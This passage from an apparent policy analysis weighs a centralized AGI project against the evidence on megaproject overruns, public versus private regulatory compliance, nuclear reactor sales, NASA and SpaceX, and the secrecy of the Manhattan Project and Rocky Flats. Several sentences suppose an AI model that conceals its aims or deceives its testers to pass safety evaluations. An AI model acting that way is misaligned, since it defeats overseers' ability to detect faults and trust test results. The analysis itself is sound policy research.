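When the mean is infinite, the average of a sample never settles, even though every project's cost is finite, because each larger sample tends to include a new worst case that raises the average. Flyvbjerg calls this recurrence of ever more extreme cases "regression to the tail". Sponsors cancel some runaway projects before their costs get that high, and the 2022 sample excludes cancelled projects. The average IT overrun of 73% is therefore a weak basis for a forecast, and a planner would do better to ask how likely a disaster is and whether the sponsor could survive one.

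Prince and Smart, working separately, also had to add a Pareto tail to their curve to fit the space missions with the worst overruns. They then tried to predict which of 69 missions would at least double in cost, using features such as complexity and initial budget. Their model correctly flagged 7 of the 17 that did and wrongly flagged 11 others, so even experienced analysts with good data struggle to predict such overruns.

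### A forecast for an invented AGI project

Reference class forecasting uses this kind of record to correct a plan. A forecaster chooses a reference class of similar past projects and ranks their overruns from smallest to largest, then plots a curve showing what share of the projects stayed below any given overrun. The sponsor decides what risk of exceeding the budget to accept, reads the matching overrun from the curve and adds it to the estimate. A sponsor who accepts even odds uses the median, while one who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget uses the overrun that 80% of the projects did not exceed. Planners first used the method in 2004, for a public transport project in Scotland, and Britain's transport department adopted it.

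Suppose a government approves an AGI project with a budget of $200 billion and a schedule of 36 months, both invented figures. One available reference class, compiled to forecast nuclear waste storage projects, combines 22 waste stores with 194 nuclear power plants. Half of these projects overran their budgets by 67% or less, and four-fifths by 202% or less. If the AGI project followed the same pattern, it would have a 50% chance of costing no more than $334 billion ($200 billion × 1.67) and an 80% chance of costing no more than $604 billion ($200 billion × 3.02). The matching schedule overruns are 40% and 104%, so it would have a 50% chance of finishing within about 50 months and an 80% chance of finishing within about 73 months.

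Other classes give very different answers.

| Reference class | Overrun | Forecast cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large public-sector IT, median | 0% | $200 billion |
| Solar farms, mean | 1% | $202 billion |
| Space missions, median | 35% | $270 billion |
| Defence projects, mean | 52% | $304 billion |
| Nuclear stores and plants, even odds | 67% | $334 billion |
| IT projects, mean | 73% | $346 billion |
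| Nuclear power plants, mean | 120% | $440 billion |
| Nuclear stores and plants, 80% level | 202% | $604 billion |

The highest forecast is three times the lowest, so a sponsor who wanted a low forecast could find a respectable reference class to support it. Using the mean for IT instead of the median would add $146 billion to the forecast. The space forecast assumes that the $200 billion is an early estimate. If that figure were a firm commitment like those of NASA's 13 recent missions, the forecast would be about $195 billion.

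Planners of fusion power plants face the same problem, since nobody has built a fleet of them. Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard*, report that Britain's fusion programme combines fission plants, large scientific facilities such as ITER, space missions and transport projects into one class. They concede that the risks in those fields may not apply to fusion, but see no other practical way to base the correction on evidence. An AGI forecaster could build a similar mixture, though AI may not belong with any of these classes.

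Data on other kinds of projects can still be useful as a lower limit. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to know how much the nuclear industry should set aside for dismantling its plants, which no country had yet done on that scale. Flyvbjerg thought he had no relevant data, but the official proposed using the overruns of roads, bridges and railways as a lower limit, assuming that dismantling reactors would be riskier, and raising the payments as experience grew.

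*The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) warns against thinking that a project has no precedent. The managers of 219 IT projects rated how unique their project was on a scale of one to ten, and each extra point was associated with an overrun about 5 percentage points higher. Causation may partly run the other way, since a project in trouble can look more unusual to its manager. But for all 59 projects rated seven or more, the same organization or industry had already done something similar. One manager gave a ten to the installation of standard warehouse software in the Czech Republic. AGI has a much better claim to be new, so the people running a centralized project would have the same temptation to ignore other projects' results and a better excuse for doing so.

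### Why estimates fall short

Reference class forecasting corrects a plan without explaining its errors. After studying 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl proposed two explanations in 2002: *optimism bias*, in which planners sincerely expect things to go better than they do, and *strategic misrepresentation*, in which planners understate costs to win approval.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, called this a false choice between error and lying and likened the conclusions to fake news. They attributed overruns more to complexity and changes in a project's scope. They also objected that the sample did not represent the world's transport projects and that measuring overruns from the decision to build inflated them. The point about scope has some merit, since a book appendix, *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, notes that a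 project with a large overrun is almost never exactly the one its planners first costed.

Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied that they had pointed out the sample's limits themselves in 2002, and that the missing projects had probably done worse. They agreed that scope grows, but said that planners know this and repeatedly leave it out of their estimates. They argued that honest, random errors would produce about as many overestimates as underestimates, but 86% of the transport projects had overrun. In Love's own earlier study, 55 of 58 Australian projects had overrun, even measured from the contract price. The co-authors also denied having presented delusion and deceit as alternatives, since a single project can suffer from both.

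Some planners have admitted to skewing forecasts. One told the researcher Martin Wachs about repeatedly lowering cost forecasts and raising passenger forecasts to satisfy a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the finished project cost more and carried fewer people than forecast, the politician blamed the planning staff.

Prince gives a similar account from inside NASA. In 1996 the agency called a meeting about a successor to the Hubble Space Telescope and told attendees to show how they could build it for $1 billion. Hubble had cost more than $3.3 billion to develop, and the new telescope was to be larger and more complex. Prince and the others wrote a report calling their cost estimates "realistic and conservative". The telescope, later named James Webb, went 450% over budget.

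These cases prove that misrepresentation happens, but not how common it is. The argument from lopsided errors is weaker than the reply suggests. Transport estimates are too low, but sincere optimism or a habit of approving the projects with the lowest estimates would produce the same pattern as lying. The argument also fails for IT, where overruns and underruns are about equally common. For IT overruns, Flyvbjerg's own group offered a technical explanation, in which a fault in one component causes faults in others that depend on it, and showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions could cause very large overruns.

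Andalib and Mills, in *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, reviewed 108 papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that researchers still disagree about the root causes. In 66 of the papers, the evidence consisted mainly of people's ratings of how much various factors mattered, and such ratings are poor evidence of whether anyone lied. Andalib and Mills suggest that bias and misrepresentation do the most harm early, before the details of a project are settled. In 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally high overruns, costs rose by about 350% on average in this early phase and by about 45% during the work itself. People who would benefit from a project without paying for it often understated its costs or overstated its benefits. The promoters of Oslo's opera house, for example, left the necessary road works out of the first estimate, and the roads ended up costing more than the opera house.

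On this account each side is partly right, because one looks mainly at early estimates and the other at what happens after contracts are signed. It also suggests checking estimates before committing to a project, a remedy that doesn't require knowing anyone's motives. Sweden puts transport projects through three approval stages, and the government can cancel at each one. Estimates at the last stage usually come close to the final cost. In Norway, outside reviewers check estimates before the budget is approved, and recent projects have come in slightly under budget on average. Prince and Smart trace extreme overruns to leaders who do not want independent estimates. A secret AGI project would have fewer independent people available to check its estimates.

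### What delay does to safety

An overrun is the difference between a project's original estimate and its actual result. A project with an unrealistic schedule can finish three years late and still finish before every rival, so these figures cannot show that a state project would be slower than the companies. Companies also build megaprojects and miss their targets.

Delay could raise or lower the risk of an accident. Managers who have promised a date may shorten tests to make up lost time, especially if they think a rival is close behind. But a late project also gives safety researchers more time, which in Gan's model reduces the risk as long as their work is making progress. Extra time does not always lead to more care. Hubble reached orbit in 1990, seven years late and after its development cost had grown by 274%, and its main mirror still had a flaw. The Channel Tunnel between Britain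 and France, by contrast, went 80% over budget and works well. The databases do not record accidents or defects, so nobody can use them to check whether late projects are more dangerous than projects that finish on time.

The thinking behind low estimates may matter more for safety than the overruns themselves. People who plan only from their own beliefs and experience tend to underestimate rare catastrophes as well as ordinary costs. *The Uniqueness Trap* cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found this narrow view of risk among NASA's top managers when he investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

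The number of projects also affects when AGI arrives. On the nuclear curve, a single project with a 36-month plan has an even chance of taking more than 50 months. If three separate companies had the same plan and odds, and their delays were independent, there would be a one in eight chance that all three took that long. Merging them would therefore tend to delay the first Western AGI, even if the government managed the work no worse than the companies, unless pooling their computers shortened the plan. People who want more time for safety research may welcome the delay, but a foreign competitor could use it to catch up.

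Megaprojects are hard to stop once they have begun. Flyvbjerg describes sponsors who commit to one design before properly comparing the alternatives, then commit more as problems mount, so their projects fail slowly. Pausing is also expensive. In a large set of construction projects, each extra year was associated with a further 4.64 percentage points of cost overrun. On a $200 billion project, that would be about $9 billion, which opponents of a safety pause could cite.

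Under the US Nunn-McCurdy rules, a weapons programme whose cost rises 50% above its original baseline, or 25% above its current one, can face cancellation unless the Defense Department restructures it and analyses what went wrong. Because only cost growth triggers these rules, they would not force a review of a dangerous AGI project that stayed within its budget.

It is harder to say whether governments overrun by more than companies do. In the 2022 IT study, public projects cost 2.1 times their estimates on average and private ones 1.4 times, although the median was close to 1 for both and the tails of the two distributions did not differ significantly in shape. The researchers got the American government's data through freedom of information requests, but only 29 of the 367 firms they asked agreed to share theirs. Firms with embarrassing records had a reason to refuse, so part of the gap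 may come from which firms agreed.

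## Studies comparing public and private operators

Comparing public and private organizations that do the same work under the same rules is a fairer test of whether governments run dangerous technology less safely than companies do. Even a reliable gap in cost overruns would not show this. Researchers have made such comparisons for power plants, hospitals and water utilities, and looser ones for nuclear reactors and spacecraft. The results are relevant mainly to two of the five safety outcomes. Records of small failures give indirect evidence about severe accidents, and records of fines show how much power a regulator has over a public body that ought to slow down or stop. None of this work covers theft, misuse by outsiders or abuse of power.

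### Violations and fines

American environmental law applies to a city's power station as well as to a company's. Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2015), used this to compare public and private ownership across 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. They estimated how much public ownership changed the results after adjusting for size, past violations and penalties, local incomes and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

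| Outcome | Typical level | Public compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| Plant or hospital breaks the Clean Air Act | 11% a year | 9% more likely |
| Plant or hospital is a "high-priority violator" | 5% a year | 20% more likely |
| Health violations at a water utility | 0.15 a year | 14% more |
| Monitoring violations at a water utility | 0.69 a year | 29% more |
| Fine for a plant or hospital that broke the law | – | 20% less likely |
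| Any sanction for a plant or hospital that broke the law | – | 1% less likely (not significant) |
| Formal action against a water utility that broke the law | – | 3% less likely (not significant) |

A 9% increase on a base of 11% is about one more violator per hundred plants and hospitals, so the difference in conduct is real but small. The largest gap was in monitoring violations, which include failing to take water samples, analyse them properly or report problems promptly. Konisky and Teodoro consider these the better measure of management, because a utility can break a health limit just by drawing water from a dirty river. Monitoring violations are also closer to what people fear from a careless AI developer, which might skip a safety test or withhold a bad result.

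Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by comparing the consequences of obeying a rule with those of breaking it. New equipment costs public and private operators the same, but a company can usually pass the expense on to its customers, while the head of a city utility must persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. The city utility also has less to lose by breaking the rule, because it has no shareholders to alarm, few competitors to lose customers to, and a better chance of escaping a fine through the courts or friendly legislators.

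Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter costs $10 million and the fine for not having one is $20 million. Without the filter, a company with a 30% chance of being fined expects to lose $6 million in fines and perhaps another $5 million in business, so it buys the filter. A city utility with a 24% chance of being fined expects to lose only $4.8 million. Getting the filter approved would also use up political goodwill worth, say, $3 million to the utility, so it doesn't buy one.

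The regulator also has reasons to be lenient with a public operator. A fine on a city utility takes money from the public the regulator is meant to protect, and a threat to close the utility is not credible if nobody else can supply the town's water. Konisky and Teodoro observe that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business. They also cite the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer that resisted environmental laws while building the Tellico Dam. After losing a series of administrative and court battles, it won an exemption from Congress. These difficulties arise even when the regulator is separate from the operator. The American nuclear weapons complex had no separate regulator for decades.

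A central AGI project would be harder to threaten than most agencies because no domestic competitor would be ready to take over its work. In 1977 the political scientists James Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued that people who want more regulation may have to leave day-to-day management in private hands, because large public enterprises and widespread regulation may be incompatible. Their argument bears on the choice between regulating AI companies and absorbing them.

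The comparison has weaknesses. The facilities were not randomly assigned to public or private owners, and a public hospital may be the last resort for patients whom private hospitals turn away. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air-pollution analysis to all facilities that report to the federal government, public ones still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. In a 2008 study of water utilities, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that public and private systems differed little in compliance. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's detailed results do contain several differences, and broadly agree with their own after accounting for differences in method.

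Most of the 346 public power plants belonged to local governments, and a small municipal power station is very different from a national AGI programme. Only 15 were federal, though federal facilities also broke the rules more often than private ones. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned against a simple case for privatization, which can reduce accountability. He suggested that stronger incentives and help with compliance costs could also improve public agencies' records.

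### Reactors before and after a sale

Nuclear reactors are a closer parallel to AGI than water utilities, because a rare failure can harm people far from the site. In the late 1990s many American states began opening their electricity markets to competition, and by 2007 utilities had transferred 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) found that the reactors became about 10% more productive, mainly because they shut down less often and for shorter periods. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) examined whether the increase in output had made the reactors less safe.

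Hausman used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much the sold and unsold reactors each changed. It accounts for improvement across the whole industry, which could distort a before-and-after comparison of the sold reactors, and for differences that may have existed all along, which could distort a comparison of the two groups after the sales. Suppose, using invented figures, that malfunctions fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.6 at the unsold ones. The sold reactors improved by 0.5 and the others by 0.3, so the estimated effect of the sales is a reduction of 0.2 malfunctions a year. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the sales.

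Hausman measured unplanned power changes that signalled a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, though the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Davis and Wolfram had counted automatic emergency shutdowns and also found fewer after the sales. The drop was not statistically significant, but they could rule out an increase of more than 5%. Safety did not decline even though the new owners apparently employed fewer people. At the six sold plants with staffing figures, staffing fell by 18%, compared with about 6.5% at plants that utilities kept.

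Hausman attributes the improvement to financial incentives. Under the old rules, a utility recovered its costs plus a set return, so its owners lost little when a reactor stopped. Independent producers lost income whenever their reactors were not running. At typical prices, a plant with two large reactors sells about $120,000 of electricity an hour, nearly all of it profit once the plant is built. A malfunction can shut a reactor for weeks, so independent producers have a financial reason to prevent malfunctions.

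This conflicts with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which every precaution slows a team down. At a working reactor, precautions can keep the plant running, so an owner seeking profit may become more careful. AI development probably involves both situations. Competition should encourage a developer to fix a model that crashes or leaks customers' data, because those failures cost the developer money at once. But a model that conceals its aims could sell well until it did serious harm, and the months needed to look for concealed aims would only delay the developer.

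The safety improvement is less certain than Hausman's first results suggested. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors of data and method in research on emergency shutdowns. They found that the effect of the sales became much smaller and less significant, and that it was not significant without the years 2008 and 2009. Hausman's *Comment* (2019) responds to these points. The dispute concerns one of Hausman's four measures, though a main one, and an effect that depends on two years is weak evidence that competition makes reactors safer. But Lei and Tsai did not find that the sales made reactors more dangerous, which was the critics' original fear.

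The two groups of reactors also differed in ways that could distort the comparison. Half of the sold reactors were in the Northeast, where utilities kept none, and two-thirds of the reactors that utilities kept were in the South. Ten reactors had been out of service for a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and utilities later sold seven of them. Reactors in such poor condition might have recovered under any owner. Davis and Wolfram checked for this in the output results but not in the safety results. When they left out all ten reactors, the gain in output fell from 10.2 to 8.2 percentage points, so recovery explains only a small part of it.

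### Who owned the reactors

Hausman's abstract calls the sellers "price-regulated public utilities", which readers could mistake for government bodies. In American usage, a public utility is any company that serves the public at regulated prices, and private investors owned most of those that ran reactors. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019), which confirmed the rise in output, defines the sales as transfers from regulated, investor-owned utilities to independent producers.

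A government body sold only two of the 48 reactors in Davis and Wolfram's list, FitzPatrick and Indian Point 3. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, approved the transfer of their licences from New York's state power authority to the private company Entergy (NRC, 2000). Some of the other reactors only moved between companies in the same corporate group. For example, Public Service Electric and Gas transferred three to PSEG Power.

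The reactor studies therefore compare two ways of paying private companies and provide almost no evidence about state ownership. They still matter for a centralized AGI project because governments usually buy advanced technology under *cost-plus* contracts, which cover a contractor's expenses and add a fee, much as the old rules did for utilities. If a government paid for AGI this way, a malfunction that halted work for a month might cost even a private developer little.

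A few companies bought most of the reactors, so the sales also put more reactors under each operator. Supporters of a central AGI project expect benefits from a similar pooling of expertise. Davis and Wolfram estimated that each additional reactor under the same operator was associated with about half a percentage point more output, but the effect was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came with the change from regulated utility to independent producer.

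### NASA and SpaceX

Spaceflight allows a more direct comparison between a government agency and a company. In *How to Solve Big Problems*, Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022) compared 181 NASA missions from 1963 to 2019 with 22 by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, from 2002 to 2021. They concluded that SpaceX was about ten times cheaper and twice as fast, and attributed the difference to strategy. NASA's *bespoke* strategy was to design each mission largely from scratch and try to reach a large goal in one leap, while SpaceX's *platform* strategy was to build a simple, repeatable design and improve it with each version.

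The tenfold figure is a rough summary of several comparisons. SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket for about $390 million, while NASA estimated that doing the work itself would have cost four to ten times as much, between $1.7 billion and $4 billion. SpaceX's larger Falcon Heavy can carry a kilogram to orbit for about $1,400. The space shuttle cost 44 times as much per kilogram, but the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon in 1969, cost only four times as much. The $1,400 matches the lowest advertised launch price divided by the rocket's maximum load, so a customer with a lighter cargo would pay more per kilogram.

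SpaceX took an average of 49 months from commitment to first launch, compared with 82 for NASA. But SpaceX was no better at keeping to its schedules, and all its projects with schedule data finished late. Its costs stayed much closer to its estimates than NASA's did, but Ansar and Flyvbjerg measured SpaceX's overruns from the contract and NASA's from the earlier decision to invest, which favours SpaceX.

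The missions also differed. Ansar and Flyvbjerg treat the two organizations as alike in almost everything but strategy, because both send payloads into space at great technical risk. But NASA's missions included Mars Observer, which carried eight scientific instruments and went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. SpaceX mostly carried other people's cargo into Earth orbit. It also started about four decades after NASA and could use what engineers had learned in between. These differences in mission and timing must explain a large part of the gap.

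Ansar and Flyvbjerg say that SpaceX "owes its very existence" to NASA's contracts. In the mid-2000s NASA became frustrated with its own projects and began to offer fixed-price instead of cost-plus contracts, so that suppliers shared the financial risk. Ansar and Flyvbjerg suggest thinking of SpaceX's rise as a comparison between NASA before and after that change. They deny that private firms are simply better, citing a British programme to computerize health records that private contractors planned and delivered. Its budget rose from £2.3 billion to £12.4 billion before the government dismantled it.

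A government that wanted AGI could copy NASA's later approach and pay fixed prices for a series of improving models. The multiyear contracts that the USCC recommended would allow this. A crash programme to reach AGI by a set date would be closer to the bespoke strategy, and Ansar and Flyvbjerg count the Manhattan Project among the attempts at a single leap. An organization that works in small steps can change course or give up after any of them, before it has spent so much that quitting seems unthinkable.

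SpaceX also learned by failing. It tested one uncertain idea after another, expected some tests to go wrong, and used the results in the next design. The method suits rockets because engineers can see an explosion and afford to lose the hardware. It would suit AI if failures were equally visible and contained, but a model capable of deceiving its testers could pass each test without revealing its faults.

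Ansar and Flyvbjerg did not measure safety, and their figures are too limited to show which operator was safer. SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy rockets had one in-flight failure in 137 launches, while NASA's shuttle had two fatal accidents in 135 flights. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. SpaceX also began carrying people only in May 2020, so most of its launches had no crew.

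### Oversight and honest reporting

Other research on reactors suggests that the regulator's attention affects safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) examined how long American officials took to review each reactor's application for an operating licence. Reactors that went through longer reviews later had fewer safety events of the kind that operators must report, even after many statistical controls. Reviews tended to take longer where state governments took part, so outside scrutiny slowed the industry and may have made it safer.

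Distance from the regulator also seems to matter. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that American nuclear plants farther from the regulator's regional office had more safety incidents and gave employees less emergency training. Neither study proves that scrutiny caused the better records, since remote plants may differ in other ways. Still, both fit Hausman's view that market incentives worked only because a strong regulator could shut down unsafe plants. A secret AGI project would, by design, keep most outside inspectors away. AI companies selling their models in a competitive market would also lack such a regulator, unless somebody had the power to switch off a dangerous model.

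Evidence from France complicates all of these comparisons. French reactors belong to EDF, a state-controlled company, and local commissions monitor each site and inform nearby residents. In *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, Bizet, Bonev and Leveque found that this monitoring made operators much more likely to report incidents as the rules require, but had little or no direct effect on safety. In the 2017 version of the work, Bizet and colleagues studied incidents reported between 2008 and 2015 alongside the commissions' yearly budgets.

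A plant under closer watch can therefore appear more dangerous because its staff report more incidents. Counts of reported incidents depend on honesty as well as safety, so an operator with a low count may be careful or may be hiding incidents. Konisky and Teodoro faced a related problem, because an official audit had found that American states under-report water violations to the federal government. They thought any bias would probably hide violations by public utilities, which would make the true gap between public and private utilities wider than their estimate.

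### Why none of this measures catastrophe

Hausman calls the risk of a catastrophe the most important one and says that it is "not directly measurable". The research assumes that plants with fewer small incidents also have a lower chance of a disaster. That is plausible, but there have been too few disasters to check it. American reactors had 831 automatic emergency shutdowns between 1999 and 2009, enough to compare groups of owners. For more serious events, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, assembled a dataset of 216 accidents and incidents, the largest then available and twice the size of the previous best.

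A decade of meltdown data could not distinguish careful new owners from careless ones. Suppose that the chance of a meltdown is one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that all 48 sold reactors run for ten years. The chance of at least one meltdown is then about 5%. If careless owners doubled the risk, it would be about 9%. In both cases the most likely result by far is no meltdown. A single AGI project would provide even less data.

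Penalties are also weakest for the worst accidents. Hausman notes that a reactor's owner has only limited liability for a catastrophe, and so has less incentive to be careful than the public needs. The economist Anthony Heyes wrote in 2002 that the Price-Anderson Act, an American law, had removed much of individual operators' liability for damage beyond the plant. Even without such a law, a company would go bankrupt long before paying for the loss of a city.

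Private operators did better in these studies because they had to pay fines and stood to lose income. Neither would do much to deter a developer from risking a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, so companies might be no more careful than governments about the worst risks. A regulator would have to act beforehand, by refusing permission to train or run a system. If governments hesitate to fine each other's power stations, they would probably find it even harder to refuse permission to their own flagship project.

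## Case histories of secret weapons programmes

The power stations and reactors in those comparisons operated openly, so regulators and researchers could count their violations. A central AGI project would probably keep much of its work secret to protect it from spies, so the closest precedents are nuclear and biological weapons programmes. They provide evidence about severe accidents, theft, abuse of power and the ability to slow down or stop, but very little about misuse by outsiders, because no weapons programme offered its product to the public.

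### Speed and central authority

In 1939 physicists were still studying nuclear fission on laboratory tables. By late summer 1945 the United States had a complete system for making atomic bombs. The historian Alex Wellerstein calls this a "near-miraculous achievement" in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013).

The Manhattan Project began with a small Uranium Committee that achieved little in its first years. After encouraging calculations arrived from Britain, the government expanded the effort and gave it to the Army Corps of Engineers. General Leslie Groves, who took command in 1942, controlled sites, contracts and security. Employment peaked in June 1944 at about 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand Americans.

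Nobody knew at first which way of making bomb fuel would succeed, so Groves paid for several at once. Three plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium by three different methods, while reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. The duplication proved useful in 1944, when scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico found that plutonium from the reactors would detonate too early in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. They kept that design for uranium and developed a more difficult one for plutonium, in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides. Both designs worked. The Manhattan Project shows that a central authority can back several approaches if it is willing to pay for them, although some of Forethought's readers feared that a single AGI project would bet on one.

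Secrecy also sped up the project. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime research, warned President Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the project. The early money therefore came from funds Roosevelt could spend at his discretion. This spared the project months of hearings, but it also kept Congress from examining what the money was for.

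### Money and purpose without outside checks

Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion, an overrun of 400%. That was extreme even for the nuclear projects in Flyvbjerg's data, although Bush was guessing the cost of factories unlike any that existed. Wellerstein describes how officials turned away members of Congress who tried to investigate, including Senator Harry Truman. Representative Albert Engel threatened to raise the matter on the House floor before giving way. Officials eventually let in a few legislators, who were to approve further funding requests and keep their colleagues quiet.

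The Manhattan Project's purpose changed as the work advanced. The scientists who first pressed for a bomb wanted to deter Germany from using one. Later, the people in charge came to assume that they would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any, and their attention moved from Germany to Japan. Fewer than a dozen people decided wartime policy on the bomb. Scientists in Chicago tried and failed to start a discussion of the change. Work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. That July, 70 scientists signed a petition asking that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, but it never reached President Truman.

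Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign on learning in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme to deter. According to Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told colleagues why he was leaving. But his colleagues at Los Alamos could have learned the same fact and most of them stayed, so secrecy cannot fully explain why the work continued. Many had spent years on the bomb, and the war with Japan was still going on. For the project to stop, somebody would have had to ask whether the original reason for hurrying still held, and secrecy left few people able to do so.

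### Races against an imagined rival

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, since German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom. But in June 1942 the German government decided against a full programme, because it expected the work to take three or four years and needed the materials and labour for other weapons. Bush requested $400 million six months later, and most of the Manhattan Project took place after Germany had dropped out of the race.

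A similar mistake followed in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the US Air Force and the CIA expected it to have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The United States hurried to build its own missiles, and Ellsberg, then at RAND, worked 70-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four missiles ready to use, against about 40 American ones. Officials classified that estimate above Top Secret, so many of the people whose work it undermined could not read it. The Army and Navy had doubted the larger figures for years, but their views had little influence.

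President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 and had the stocks destroyed. Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and partly for that reason they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

In each case the rival's secrecy caused the original mistake. A more open US government would still not have known what Hitler had decided, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the missile scare by boasting of weapons that did not exist. Secrecy at home made the mistakes last longer, because it kept contrary evidence from people who might have acted on it. Yet secret intelligence also corrected the missile estimate, and some errors underestimated the rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. The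 imagined races may have brought the bomb forward by ten years and the missiles by five, but these figures are guesses.

A centralized AGI project could make the same error if it justified its haste with classified reports about China. Outsiders who doubt that China is racing, such as Rendall and colleagues, could not check the evidence.

### Hazards that workers could not see

Compartmentalization protects a design because no single worker can give all of it away, but it can also keep workers from learning about deadly hazards in their own work. Richard Feynman, who worked on the bomb, gave an example in the lecture *Los Alamos from Below* (1975). The army had told the staff of a uranium plant at Oak Ridge so little that they did not know how water affects a chain reaction. Water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount of enriched uranium can start a deadly reaction in solution than when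 it is dry. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain it, and the army let him do so only after he said that the laboratory would otherwise not accept responsibility for the plant's safety.

After the war the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme, kept many of the same rules. The AEC's Rocky Flats plant near Denver, run under contract by Dow Chemical, made the plutonium cores of American weapons from 1952. According to Westword's *Bombs Away!*, workers carried one badge for the site and another for their own building, and could talk only with the people they worked with. The rules also covered health and safety scientists. Edward Putzier, one of the first at the plant, recalled that nobody could enter another building without high-level permission.

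Secrecy even harmed the choice of site for the Rocky Flats plant. In 1951 the AEC's consultants searched several states without telling their governors. They relied on wind records from an airport about 20 miles east of Rocky Flats and concluded that the prevailing wind came from the south. It blows from the plant towards Denver and its northern suburbs. An open search would have given people who knew the area a chance to correct them.

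### Two fires at Rocky Flats

On the evening of 11 September 1957, scraps of plutonium caught fire by themselves in a glove box, a cabinet with built-in gloves for handling dangerous material. *Task 3&4 Final Draft Report* (ChemRisk, 1992), part of a study for the state of Colorado, reproduces the plant's own account. Carbon dioxide did not put the fire out. Staff turned the ventilation fans to high speed, and the draught fed a second fire in the exhaust filters. The plant had known for some time that these filters were flammable, but had found no others on the market that could contain the contamination. Staff put out the fire in the room with water, without being sure that it would not start a chain reaction. A minute later, gases exploded in the exhaust system, and the filters burned into the night.

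In *The 1969 Rocky Flats Fire* (2022), the fire engineer Bruce Campbell estimates that the fire probably released 4 to 25 grams of plutonium. A newspaper in Ohio reported the fire within two days. But Albright and O'Neill report in *The Lessons of Nuclear Secrecy at Rocky Flats* that nobody told the public or the state government about the plutonium, and that the federal government did not even confirm that the plant handled it.

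The second fire began on 11 May 1969, when a briquette of pressed plutonium chips ignited in another building. A year earlier the plant had added more than a million pounds of shielding, mostly flammable, to reduce the radiation reaching its workers. Storage containers made of the same materials blocked the heat detectors and fuelled the fire. The AEC's investigators found that the plant had fire experts who advised managers on request, but no central body responsible for judging overall safety.

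Thirty-three firefighters and guards took nearly six hours to control the fire. Their captain started using water within seven minutes, despite instructions to be extremely careful with it. Campbell lists several reasons why no chain reaction followed and concludes that the crew was lucky. Less than a gram of plutonium escaped. General Edward Giller, who directed the AEC's military work, told Congress in 1970 that a slightly bigger fire might have been impossible to contain and could have contaminated hundreds of square miles.

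Albright and O'Neill blame secrecy and the emphasis on production. They write that the plant ignored many AEC fire standards for much of its history, as well as the lessons of the 1957 fire. Campbell confirms that the building fell short of the AEC's minimum standards, which did not then require sprinklers. But the plant did respond to the 1957 fire by replacing the flammable filters and starting to install sprinklers in the building that burned in 1969, although after 12 years the sprinklers worked only on the second floor.

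Pressure to produce could explain much of that delay without any secrecy. Jim Kelly, a union leader at the plant, told Westword that production came first and that managers suggested less frightening work to people who raised safety concerns. But secrecy removed outside pressure on those managers. That pressure arrived after 1969. According to *Public Awareness and Resistance to Rocky Flats*, by the campaign group Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship, most people in Denver knew little about the plant until the scientists Edward Martell and Stuart Poet found plutonium outside its fence. Geesaman (1972) noted in *Plutonium and Public Health* that the amounts were orders of magnitude larger than expected. The plant then admitted to releases it had not disclosed.

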